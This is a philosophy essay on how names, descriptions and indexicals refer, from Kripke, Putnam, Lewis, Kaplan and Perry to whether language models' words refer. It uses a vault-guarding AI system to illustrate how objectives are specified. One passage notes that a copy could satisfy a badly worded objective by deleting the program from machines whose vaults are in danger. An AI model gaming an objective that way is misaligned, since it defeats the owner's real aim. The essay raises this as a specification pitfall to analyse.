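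The speaker does not have to know the chain either. Strawson had suggested in a footnote that one person's reference may rely on another's, so that "Gödel" might mean "the man Jones calls Gödel". Kripke points out that speakers can forget or misremember where they learned a name. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the orator, but now thinks it came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's account implies that the speaker refers to the spy, but on Kripke's account the reference is still to the orator, because it depends on the name's actual history rather than on what the speaker believes about that history.

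It is difficult to say which links in a causal chain preserve a name's reference. Kripke requires that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. But a causal chain also runs from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, and children who use the name are probably not referring to him. Kripke did not specify the remaining conditions.

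Gareth Evans found cases in which a name's reference changes even though everybody intends to follow established usage. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island, thinking he was using it as others did. Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two babies after their mothers have named them. Decades later, "Jack" surely refers to the man everyone calls Jack, although his mother gave that name to the other baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Devitt's solution is to count later encounters as well as the original naming. Each time people apply a name to something in front of them, they ground the name in that thing a little more, and after enough groundings the reference can shift.

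Suppose a clerk at the vault accidentally swaps the labels of A and B. The next morning, "Alpha" still refers to A. But if everyone then insures, polishes and exhibits B as "Alpha" for ten years, Devitt's account implies that the name has come to refer to B. Nobody decided on the change, and it has no exact date. An owner who wants A back would therefore do better to tie the order to the name as people used it on the day the order was given, rather than to whatever "Alpha" refers to later.

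Descriptions play some role even in Devitt's account. A person who points at A and says "Alpha" might be naming the stone, one facet of it or the whole display. Devitt therefore holds that the namer must think of the object as belonging to some general kind, such as animal or material object, and must be right about the kind. Thinking of the object as a stone rules out the facet and the display, but it is the causal contact that distinguishes A from B.

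### Fixing a reference without giving a meaning

Kripke also argued that names behave differently from descriptions when people talk about what might have happened. A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same object in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. "The US president in 1970" is not rigid, because it picks out Richard Nixon but would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if he had won the election. "Nixon" is rigid, because Nixon might have lost or had another name, but nobody else could have been Nixon. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that the chain picture accounts for this, since the causal history that connects a name to its bearer is a matter of actual fact and stays the same while we consider other possibilities.

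A description can still be used to introduce a name. In Kripke's example, somebody stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick S at a certain time. They can then say that S would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. That remark would be absurd if "one metre" meant "the length of S". The description is used once to pick out a length, and "one metre" then refers to that length in every situation under discussion. Kripke calls this fixing the reference, as opposed to giving the meaning.

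This distinction affects what an objective requires. Suppose A is the heaviest diamond in the vault, and the owner writes, "Alpha is the heaviest diamond in the vault. Keep Alpha safe." If the description gives the meaning of "Alpha", the order is *de dicto*, and the system could meet it by putting a heavier stone that no thief wants in the vault and letting A be stolen. If the description only fixes the reference, the system uses it once, when the order arrives, to identify A, and must then judge every plan by what happens to A.

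But a rigid name can still be given to the wrong thing. If the description alone fixes the reference, and a heavier diamond is lying unnoticed in a drawer, "Alpha" rigidly names the stone in the drawer. For the same reason, descriptivists gain little by making their descriptions rigid. Raatikainen explains in *Theories of Reference* that "the philosopher who actually drank hemlock" picks out Socrates in every possible situation, which answers Kripke's point about what might have been. But adding "actually" doesn't help when speakers are ignorant or wrong, since "the person who actually invented the atomic bomb" still doesn't pick out Einstein.

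Sometimes, though, whatever fits the description is what the speaker meant. The astronomer Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet was disturbing it. If he named that planet Neptune before anyone had seen it, as Kripke supposes, he fixed the reference by description. He had no other candidate in mind, so he could not have meant anything else. The London police likewise used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The method can fail, because similar reasoning about Mercury led to the name "Vulcan" for a planet that does not exist. Le Verrier's description was also not qualitative, because it mentioned Uranus and relied on the effects of the unseen planet.

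### What the words refer to and what the speaker refers to

Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that people use descriptions in two ways. Suppose a guest at a party looks at a man across the room and says, "The man with champagne in his glass is happy," but the man's glass contains water. Donnellan called this use referential. The guest has a certain man in mind and uses the description to draw attention to him, which can work even though the description is false of him. Now suppose a waiter has seen nobody but notices that one glass of champagne is gone from the tray, and says the same words about whoever took it. This use is attributive, and it concerns whoever fits the description.

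In the lectures Kripke was tentatively inclined to think that Donnellan's observation has little to do with the meaning of descriptions. He distinguished what a speaker refers to from the semantic referent, which for a description is the one thing that satisfies it. If another man in the room does have champagne, he is the semantic referent of the guest's words, even though the guest was referring to the water drinker. On this view, Russell's analysis of "the" can stand. Kripke argued that the same distinction applies to names. Suppose two people see Smith raking leaves, mistake him for Jones and say that Jones is raking the leaves. In a sense they have referred to Smith, but nobody would conclude that "Jones" is sometimes a name of Smith.

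In the order to protect "the diamond on the top shelf", the semantic referent is the stone that the clerk left there, but the owner was referring to A. Kripke's distinction does not settle which stone the system should protect, because that depends on what the owner is entitled to expect, but it does suggest a way to find out. Kripke observes that speakers withdraw such a description as soon as they learn the facts. An owner who responds "then I meant the one in the drawer" was using the description referentially, while one who responds "fine, guard whatever is on that shelf" was not.

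A speaker can also intend to refer to two things at once. In an example from McKinsey's *Names and Intentionality* (1978), a man comes home with a friend, sees a cat on the kitchen floor and says "This is Nana." The cat is really Jemima, one of Nana's offspring. The man intends to refer both to the cat in front of him and to Nana. McKinsey settles the conflict by asking which intention explains the other. The man wants to apply "Nana" to this cat only because he wants to refer to Nana and thinks the cat is her. So the name refers to Nana, and the statement is false. By the same reasoning, if an owner wants the stone on the top shelf guarded only because they believe it is the family diamond, their primary intention is about the family diamond.

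McKinsey takes the case as support for descriptivism. The man's primary intention could be to refer to "the cat he raised from a kitten", and only Nana fits that description. McKinsey holds that nobody can have an absent object in mind without a description that only that object satisfies. Kripke's Feynman example is a counterexample if somebody who can say only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" still has him in mind. The case of Nana doesn't show whether such a person does, because the man knows a great deal about his cat.

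### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's best-known argument about reference, from 1975, concerns a kind of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet much like ours, where the liquid in the rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have associated the same qualitative description with the word "water". Putnam held that the word nevertheless referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

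Evans made the corresponding point about individuals in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He asked what makes one identical twin, rather than the other, the one somebody loves, and answered that no specification in the lover's mind could do this. If he is right, nothing in the owner's mental description of A makes it a description of A rather than of B.

Frank Jackson and David Chalmers answer the Twin Earth argument with the description "the watery stuff found around here", where "here" accounts for the difference between the planets. Raatikainen objects that water is a convenient example because everybody knows so much about it. Medieval peasants who heard their priest read about gazelles, spikenard and myrrh might not have known which were animals and which were plants. If they could still talk about gazelles, they did so without any description like "the watery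 stuff".

### Rearranging what every word refers to

In his permutation argument (*Reason, Truth and History*, 1981), Putnam claimed that requiring certain sentences to be true can never settle what all the words of a language refer to, because one can change what every name refers to without changing whether any sentence is true.

A language about three objects is enough to see how this works. The objects are stone A, stone B and the vault, V. A is inside the vault and B is not. Take a rearrangement that sends A to B, B to V and V to A, and apply it to names and predicates together:

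| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | A | B |
| "Beta" | B | V |
| "Vault" | V | A |
| "is a diamond" | A and B | B and V |
| "is inside" | A is inside V | B is "inside" A |

The sentences keep their truth values for the following reasons:

1. "Alpha is inside Vault" is true on the ordinary interpretation because A is inside V. On the rearranged interpretation, "Alpha" refers to B and "Vault" to A, and "is inside" now holds between B and A. So the sentence is still true.
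2. "Beta is inside Vault" is false on the ordinary interpretation. On the rearranged one it concerns V and A, in that order, and "is inside" does not hold between them. So it is still false.
3. In general, a predicate is true of an object's replacement exactly when it was true of the object. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does anything built from simple sentences with "not" and "and".
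4. "Something is a diamond" was true because of A, and it is now true because of A's replacement, B. Since every object is the replacement of exactly one object, this works for every sentence with "something" or "everything".

Unlike the proof about Black's iron spheres, this proof doesn't require symmetry, because it reinterprets the predicates to match the rearranged objects. It works for any rearrangement, in a world of any size.

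Putnam extended the result from actual truth to truth in every possible situation. In his example, the sentence "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every situation under the new interpretation, even though "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world. The vault example can be extended the same way if "is inside" holds between B and A in exactly those situations where A is really inside V. If a thief carries A away, "Alpha is inside Vault" becomes false on both interpretations.

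This greatly limits the argument's consequences for an objective. A system that acts to keep the sentence "Alpha is inside Vault" true would have to lock the same door on either interpretation, because in every situation the sentence is true if and only if A is in the vault. So the rearrangement changes what "Alpha" refers to without changing what the system has to do. Putnam's argument undermines the idea that the truth of whole sentences could be enough to make "Alpha" a name of A.

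The problem is worse if nothing fixes the truth conditions of the sentences either, as David Lewis discussed in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). If the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the speaker's total theory true, then any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, as long as the world contains enough things. A vault system's theory could still include "Alpha is inside Vault" after the theft without being false, because the words could refer to other objects that make the sentence true. Lewis took it as obvious that theories can be false, and concluded that something besides fit must constrain reference.

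Lewis proposed that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what words refer to. Members of the class of diamonds are really similar to one another, while the class that contains just stone B and the vault is an arbitrary grouping. On Lewis's view, this difference exists whether or not anybody thinks about it, and the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fit with eligibility. "Is a diamond" therefore refers to diamonds. Similarly, a whole stone is a more eligible referent than half a stone together with part of a shelf.

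Putnam objected that any such constraint is "just more theory". If a philosopher adds "words refer to what causes their use", one can reinterpret "refer" and "cause" along with all the other words so that the sentence still comes out true. Lewis replied that this confuses the constraint with a statement of it. He required the interpretation to respect eligibility, which is different from requiring the sentence "reference respects eligibility" to come out true. A bolt likewise keeps a door shut whatever the word "bolt" refers to in the manual. Putnam found it mysterious that the world by itself should single out one relation as reference.

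Lewis seems to me too quick to treat eligibility as enough to settle what a singular objective refers to, but the "just more theory" objection is weaker than his position.

If a causal link between stone A and the label "Alpha" exists, it exists whatever the word "cause" refers to. Eligibility, however, cannot distinguish between duplicates. A and B are both whole diamonds of the same cut and weight, so an interpretation on which "Alpha" refers to B is just as eligible as one on which it refers to A. Something else has to make "Alpha" refer to A, and the obvious candidate is the label's history.

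### Causal descriptivism

Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson have all defended causal descriptivism, which turns that history into a description. On this view, a speaker who uses "Gödel" associates the name with a description like "whatever stands at the origin of the chain leading to this word". In Kripke's story the man at the origin of the chain is Gödel, not Schmidt, so the description fits the right man. The same kind of description fits Feynman when the speaker knows nothing of his physics, and Peano when the speaker is wrong about the axioms.

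Its defenders think this vindicates descriptions. Kripke's own method gives them some support. He tells his audience a story about Gödel and Schmidt and expects them to judge correctly whom the name "Gödel" refers to. Jackson argues that people could not do this unless they already implicitly understood how names come to refer, and that this understanding supplies the description. Speakers' intentions also seem to decide which causal links count. Someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" breaks the chain by deciding to use the name in a new way. Kripke even grants that somebody could decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and would then be referring to Schmidt.

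Critics answer that the description only reintroduces the causal anchor. Raatikainen reports two objections from Devitt and Kim Sterelny. The first is that the view requires every competent speaker to have the correct theory of reference, which perhaps nobody has. The second is that the description is redundant, because if the name already has the right causal relation to its bearer, that relation is enough to explain the reference. Kripke had anticipated the move, and credits Robert Nozick with the point behind it, which is that given any true theory of what makes an object the referent of a name, one can trivially write the description "the object that meets those conditions".

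The view also has trouble with the meaning of names. "Köln" and "Cologne" seem to mean the same, but "the origin of the chain leading to 'Köln'" and "the origin of the chain leading to 'Cologne'" do not. Kroon and Jackson reply that their descriptions only fix reference. According to Raatikainen, Kroon accepts that the descriptions then no longer explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative. Explaining this had been one of the main reasons to believe in descriptions.

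One can test the two answers by removing either the chain or the description and keeping the other. Suppose a software fault creates a label, D7, that no stone caused, and the system stores the description "the stone at the origin of the chain leading to D7". Nothing fits that description. Now take D1, the label created when the owner held up A, and suppose the system stores no description of how it arose. D1 still seems to be a label for A. This favours the critics, but descriptions may still be needed. The lamp, the lens and the owner's hand also helped to cause D1, so something has to make it a label for the stone rather than the lamp. That could be a general word such as "stone", or the purpose for which the engineers built the system.

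A stored description of the chain can be useful even if the chain itself determines what D1 refers to. With it, a system can search its logs for the moment D1 first appeared and check whether the stone on the shelf is the stone from that moment. But the description is not qualitative, because it contains the words "this word" or the label itself.

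## Do "this", "here" and "I" add something that no description contains?

The description "the stone at the origin of the chain leading to this word" depends on the word "this", just as the description of one region in a very large universe depended on "here". If these words, called indexicals, only abbreviate longer descriptions, an engineer could write the full description into an objective instead. John Perry and David Lewis argued in 1979 that no such description exists. Most philosophers came to agree, but sceptics have since argued that Perry's and Lewis's examples show much less than people thought.

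### The rule and what it yields

Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, separated two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is the rule that competent speakers know, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The content is what the expression contributes to what somebody says on a particular occasion. Both can be treated as functions:

- Character takes a context (a speaker, a time, a place and the situation they are in) and gives a content.
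- Content takes a possible situation and gives an object or, for a whole sentence, a truth value.

If the guard at the vault and the guard at the jeweller's each type "I am alone here", the two sentences have the same character but different contents, and one may be true while the other is false. Conversely, "today is quiet", typed on Monday, has the same content as "yesterday was quiet", typed on Tuesday, although the rules for "today" and "yesterday" differ.

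The rule for an indexical determines what the word refers to, but it is not part of what the speaker says. If "I" meant the same as "the person who utters this", a speaker could truthfully say "If nobody had uttered this, I would not exist." Kaplan held that pointing works the same way. Suppose the owner points at stone A and says "that stone was my grandmother's". If a clerk had put A in a drawer an hour earlier and left stone B in its place, the same gesture would have picked out B. But what the owner actually said is about A, and it would have been true even if the clerk had swapped the stones.

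Kaplan also invented the word "dthat", which turns any description into a term that refers to whatever actually fits it. According to the formal clause in *Four Dthats* (Predelli 2019), "dthat[the F]", used in a context c and evaluated in a possible situation w, denotes the one thing that is the F in the situation of c. The situation w doesn't affect what the expression denotes, so the expression is rigid. In an objective, "dthat[the heaviest diamond in the vault]" would therefore work like the name "Alpha" when the description only fixes the name's reference, and it could still pick out the wrong stone, as the name could.

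Predelli notes two well-known readings of "dthat". On one, it only makes the description rigid, and on the other, the object is part of what the speaker says but the description is not. An engineer must similarly choose whether the system's record of A should keep the original description. Keeping it would let the system check its records against the facts at the time of the order.

The rules for indexicals also do not always settle what a word refers to. "Here" might mean the shelf, the room or the building, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Kaplan's treatment of "here" and "now" as pure indexicals problematic. Kaplan himself noticed a difficulty with recorded messages. On an answering machine, the "now" in "I am not here now" refers to the time of playback, not the time of recording. Similarly, if an owner writes the order "guard the diamond that is here now" on Monday,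 a thief swaps the stones on Tuesday and the system first runs the order on Wednesday, the order could refer to either stone. A date in the order would settle which one.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his cart only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess".

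Perry argues that nobody can state this new belief without "I" and still explain why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The same goes for any description. If he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to a different store but forgotten both, the description would not have fit him, but he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

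A *de re* belief doesn't solve the problem either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a shopper with a leaking sack in one of them and doesn't recognise himself. He points at the reflection and says "he is making a mess". He now believes of John Perry that John Perry is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch the man in the mirror. A program could make the same mistake. Suppose its objective is to slow down whichever machine is overloading a network, and it is running on that machine. If it sends more queries to find the machine, it makes the overload worse, even though its objective concerns the right machine.

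Time and place raise similar cases. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office until he realises that it starts now. A hiker who wrote the guidebook to a wilderness cannot use it because he doesn't know which lake he is standing beside. Two lost campers with the same guidebook could agree about everything in it and still disagree about where they are.

Perry's solution was to separate the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. All shoppers ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. The state corresponds roughly to Kaplan's character, and the belief to his content. As time passes, people have to change their state to keep the same belief, for example from "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting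 has begun". Rip Van Winkle woke after twenty years still in the state he had fallen asleep in, and so acquired false beliefs, including that he was young.

### Two gods on two mountains

Perry had lost track of one fact about the supermarket, but Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave an example in which no such information is missing. He imagined a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. A proposition here is a set of possible worlds, and knowing it means knowing that one's own world is in the set.

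Unlike Black's two iron spheres, the two gods differ from each other, and "the god on the tallest mountain" fits exactly one of them. Both gods know that it does, but each lacks the further knowledge of whether he himself is the god it singles out.

Names would not help. Lewis considers an opponent who thinks there is a second possible world, qualitatively identical to the first, in which the gods have traded places. On this view, a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which world is actual. Lewis replies that the god could know that too and still not know which of the actual world's two mountains he is on. Similarly, a vault system whose database listed every machine by name and location would still need other information to identify the machine it was running on.

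Lewis called attitudes about oneself as oneself *de se*, and argued that their objects are properties, not propositions. When a god learns that he lives on the tallest mountain, he ascribes to himself the property of living there. The same is true of wants. Both gods might want their world to be exactly as it is and not care which of them they are. If one then came to want to be the god who throws manna, he would want something more, but there is no further proposition for him to want.

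### One program on two machines

Centred worlds are another way to express the same idea. A centred world is a possible world together with a position in it, such as a place and time or a particular individual. Lewis took the idea from Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with two such cats, one may be on a roof while the other is in a dog's jaws, so we can't say whether the cat wants this world until we centre it on one of the cats.

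Suppose an engineer installs a program on machine 1, next to vault 1, with the objective "protect the vault beside the machine running this program". Someone then copies the program to machine 2, next to vault 2. If "this program" refers to the code, the description no longer picks out a single vault, because two machines are running that code. If it refers to the running copy, the objective has one character but two contents, and each copy protects the vault beside it. If the program replaced the description with the label "vault 1" before anyone copied it, as "dthat" would suggest, both copies protect vault 1.

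A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the objective. An ordinary utility function, U(w), depends only on the world w, so two copies of a system with the same U and the same beliefs about the world must rank all outcomes in the same order. A utility function over centred worlds, V(w, i), also depends on the copy's position i, so two copies running identical code can rank outcomes in opposite orders.

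Suppose there is only one security team, and any vault it guards is certain to stay safe. Without the team, vault 1 has a 20% chance of staying safe and vault 2 has a 90% chance. The table shows where each copy would send the team, and the expected utility of that choice and of the alternative.

| What the utility function counts | Copy on machine 1 | Copy on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether vault 1 is safe, U(w) | Vault 1 (1 against 0.2) | Vault 1 (1 against 0.2) |
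| How many of the two vaults are safe, U(w) | Vault 1 (1.9 against 1.2) | Vault 1 (1.9 against 1.2) |
| Whether the copy's own vault is safe, V(w, i) | Vault 1 (1 against 0.2) | Vault 2 (1 against 0.9) |

With the centred function, the copies compete for the team. The second copy would take the team away from vault 1, where it adds 80 percentage points of safety, to add 10 at vault 2. An owner who wants both diamonds safe should therefore prefer the uncentred function in the second row, but it must be worded carefully. The objective "Every vault beside a machine running this program is safe" also mentions no position, but a copy could meet it by deleting the program from any machine whose vault is in danger.

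A system whose objective has no centre can still need beliefs that have one, such as which machine it is on. Suppose both copies have the objective of keeping as many vaults safe as possible, and both have complete plans of both sites, but neither knows which machine it is on. The command "left" locks vault 1 when sent from machine 1, "right" locks vault 2 when sent from machine 2, and the other combinations do nothing. If the copies are identical and both send "left", they lock only vault 1. If each copy first reads its machine's serial number and looks it up in the plans, they can lock both.

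Lewis makes this point with Rudolf Lingens, Perry's example of an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener library, where it is up. He has read that there is a lost amnesiac in each. If both go down, only the one at Stanford gets out, so the same world contains a good case and a bad case. Lingens has to distinguish the two to decide what to do, and a probability for the world as a whole does not distinguish them. Lewis notes that decision theory hardly has to change. One assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds and calculates expected utility as before.

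### Is there anything special about "I"?

Stokke separates two claims that often go together, though one could accept either without the other. Essentialism holds that *de se* thoughts are necessary for intentional action, and exceptionalism holds that they require philosophers to depart from orthodox accounts of belief and desire.

Cappelen and Dever (2013), in *The Inessential Indexical*, reject both. They argue that Perry's cases show only that replacing an indexical in an explanation of action with another expression for the same thing can make the explanation false. But this also happens without indexicals. Suppose the vault system with separate records for the vault diamond and lot 14 learns that lot 14 is the vault diamond, and so stops packing lot 14 for shipment. "It believed that the vault diamond was the vault diamond" does not explain the change, although "lot 14" and "the vault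 diamond" refer to the same stone. Philosophers have known about this kind of failure since Frege discussed Hesperus and Phosphorus, and they have not taken it to show that beliefs about planets are a special kind of belief.

In *The Myth of the De Se*, Magidor (2015) argues mainly against Lewis's claim that the objects of attitudes have to be centred worlds. Lewis's own paper contains a difficulty that sceptics can use. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, then "2 + 2 = 4" and "123 + 456 = 579" are the same proposition, since both are true in every world. Lewis admits that he doesn't know how to treat ignorance of such truths, and sets it aside because he suspects it is a separate problem. If it is not separate, the two gods example may only be further evidence that sets of worlds are too coarse to represent what people believe.

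Ruth Millikan preceded the sceptics. Cappelen and Dever, reviewing a book by José Luis Bermúdez, credit her with an early and powerful criticism of Perry in 1990. Millikan argued that to act, a person needs an inner name for themselves that is connected in the right way to their dispositions to act. The name always refers to the same person, so it need not be an indexical. Cappelen and Dever similarly describe an agent with an inventory of actions it can perform, each described without indexicals. If an agent called François believes that François will be shot unless François ducks, it can perform the action "François ducks".

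Morgan (2023), who rejects the sceptics' position, compares it to a remark about mammals native to Wyoming or France. These mammals have important things in common, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals do. Sceptics hold that thoughts about oneself likewise share only what all thoughts share. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, also maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally intended. According to García-Carpintero (2017), in *The philosophical significance of the De Se*, Perry and Lewis left a choice between two traditional assumptions about what people believe: that different people can believe the same thing, and that what they believe is true or false absolutely, not just relative to a person.

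The best reply to the sceptics is that the cases are not quite parallel. When the vault system learns that lot 14 is the vault diamond, it accepts a new sentence that contains no indexical. A god who learns which mountain he lives on need not accept any new sentence about mountains or gods, because he already knew them all. Two agents may therefore agree on every sentence without indexicals and still have reason to act differently. The sceptics can answer that the gods are too strange to build a theory on, since it is unclear how anyone could know that much without knowing which god he was.

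Copied programs show where each side is right. Suppose the program on machine 1 has Millikan's kind of inner name for its machine, "M1", and an inventory that includes "M1 locks vault 1". The program works without any indexical. But if someone copies it to machine 2 without changing the name or the inventory, the copy will send a signal to its own lock and wrongly record that M1 has locked vault 1. A person can manage with one fixed inner name because nobody copies people. A program that has to work on any machine needs something like the rule for "I", which picks out whichever machine the program is running on.

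But the rule need not be a symbol in the program's memory. If the program only sends the command "lock", and each machine's cable runs to the vault beside it, every copy locks its own vault without representing where it is. In this case the sceptics seem right about action. The program needs to represent its own position only when it has to apply general information, such as a site plan or a message about vault 2, to the lock it controls.

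### Seeing a stone before describing it

Perry thought it plausible that "I" and "now" could replace other indexicals. "That is Gilmore Lake" might mean "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake". Lewis built a general account of *de re* belief along these lines. To ascribe a property to a thing under a description, a person must stand in some relation to that thing alone, and must ascribe to themselves the property of standing in that relation to something with the first property. The ascription is *de re* only if the relation is also suitable, which usually means it includes a causal connection, so "the stone I am looking at" qualifies but "the shortest spy" does not.

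In "Belief De Re" (1977), Tyler Burge argued that this sort of approach puts too much into the believer's concepts. In his example, an observer who sees a man approaching through fog can believe of him that he is wearing a red cap, without seeing him well enough to describe him in a way that fits nobody else. For Burge, a *de re* belief requires a contextual relation to the object that the believer's concepts do not fully capture. The observer could say "the man approaching us now", but that phrase singles him out only because of where and when the observer uses it. By the same reasoning, a blurred camera image of A could support a belief about A even if it would match a thousand other stones.

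Gareth Evans required more than Burge did. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he held that people cannot think about an object unless they know which object it is. In his example, somebody once briefly saw two indistinguishable steel balls rotating about a point, and now believes nothing about one that they don't also believe about the other. Evans thought it plausible that this person cannot think about just one of the balls. People easily meet his requirement in ordinary perception, because they receive information from the object and can work out where it is relative to their bodies. A system that receives video of A from a camera whose location it does not know seems to meet Burge's condition, since the image comes from A. On Evans's account, the system may also need to be able to find out where A is.

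Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, claim that visual attention can fix what "that" refers to before the viewer applies any concept. The philosopher John Campbell explained the reference of concepts by relating them to the content of experience. Raftopoulos and Müller object that experience is itself a representation, so this explanation relates one representation to another and leaves open how either connects with the world. They think that only a causal process that does not rely on concepts can stop the regress.

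They find this process in what psychologists call object files. When people attend to something, the visual system opens a temporary record, mainly of where the thing is and how it has moved. Colour and shape are added later, and the thing is recognised as a house or a stone later still. Two identical red squares get separate files because they are in different places. In experiments by Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm in 1988, a cue marked some of a set of identical objects, and participants were able to follow the marked ones as all the objects moved about independently.

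The experiments are good evidence that people can keep track of an object without a description that fits only that object. They are weaker evidence that reference involves no concepts, because the participants understood the instructions and knew what they were supposed to follow. But the account suggests how a record could be about stone A rather than the lamp that lit it. The visual system divides a scene into separate bodies that persist through time, and this may partly replace the general word "stone" in picking out what the record is about.

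An object file lasts only as long as the visual system can follow the object. Raftopoulos and Müller discuss two men who see the same stranger on the train every morning and one evening see him interviewed on television without recognising him. Since they haven't followed his path from the train to the studio, each has two files for one man. A watcher who looked away while somebody swapped stone A for stone B could make the opposite mistake and keep one file for both stones.

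### A system that has text but no senses

A vault system that exchanges only text can have every rule in Kaplan's account, including the rule that "that" needs something to complete it, but it may lack the context. If the owner points at A and says "guard that", and the system receives a transcript, the transcript omits the gesture. Kaplan distinguishes such an incomplete demonstrative from one whose gesture fails, as when somebody points at a hallucination or at two intertwined vines. Here the owner's gesture succeeded, so the system should ask what the owner pointed at and not conclude that there was no stone.

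On Lewis's account, the system resembles Lingens with his books. It can learn what the world is like by reading more, but Lingens could work out where he was only because he also perceived something of his surroundings. The text system's closest equivalent to perception is receiving a message. This relates it to one particular thing, the message, so it can use the description "the diamond that belongs to the sender of the message I am now reading". If the sender owns only A, the description fits A and not B, even if nothing in the message distinguishes them. Whether this gives the system a *de re* belief about A depends on whether a causal route through the sender's words is close enough to count.

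Cappelen and Dever would see no special problem here, because a system that can use names can have beliefs and objectives about A, and needs only a reliable connection between those and the commands it sends. It is unclear whether a message meets Burge's condition by relating the system to the stone in the right way, or relates it only to the message and its sender. Evans's requirement is harder to meet, because the system does not perceive any stone and cannot work out where one is in relation to itself. But he applied the requirement differently to different kinds of thought, and a system that knew A's address might meet it without being able to think of A as "that stone".

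On Raftopoulos and Müller's account, the text system has no object file, and so no perceptual demonstratives of its own. They leave open how concepts of things a speaker has not perceived refer, but they expect each use to depend on a causal chain that starts from a direct encounter. For the text system, that encounter would have to be someone else's.

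## Do a language model's words refer to particular objects?

People now often give AI systems their objectives as ordinary text. The vault system without senses could be a language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of a text) connected to the locks and to the owner's messages. Suppose the owner types "keep Alpha safe", where "Alpha" is the name for stone A. The owner refers to A, whatever receives the message. The dispute is about whether "Alpha" in the model's replies and commands also refers to A, and whether anything inside the model is about A.

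### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as ink marks or bytes, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions a speaker can use them to communicate, which usually concern something outside language. They held that a system cannot recover these intentions from training text, because the text contains only the expressions.

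Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It has never seen either island and starts with no English, but it learns to predict one castaway's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only send vague praise, because praise followed similar messages earlier. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no useful answer.

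Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the question about the bear and got a useless reply. Later models have weakened this part of their argument. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the octopus. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to have no meaning except what the castaways read into them, though Coelho Mollo and Millière later argue against this intuition.

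Bender and Koller also point out that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This shows that the octopus can't identify what a word refers to, but it leaves open what determines the reference. Suppose the castaways call one leaning palm Old Tom, and the octopus sends the message "Old Tom will fall in the next storm". If the palm survives, the castaway who got the message will think the message was wrong about that tree, although the octopus could not tell Old Tom from a piece of coral. Bender and Koller would reply that she supplies all the meaning herself.

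### Inheriting a name's reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a word can refer to something even if its user cannot recognise that thing. They compare two ways in which the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student texts it to someone after reading the same mistake in a one-sentence article. The ants' pattern is not about anybody, but the student's message is a false claim about Peano, even though the only substantial thing the student believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Unlike the ants, the student is part of the chain of use that Kripke described, which runs through the article back to Peano.

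A language model's training text has this kind of history too. People wrote "Peano" to refer to Peano, and the model's use of the word descends from theirs, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers, not on whether it has seen or touched anything. They don't claim to have proved that its words do refer. In their closing example, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to converse on it, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

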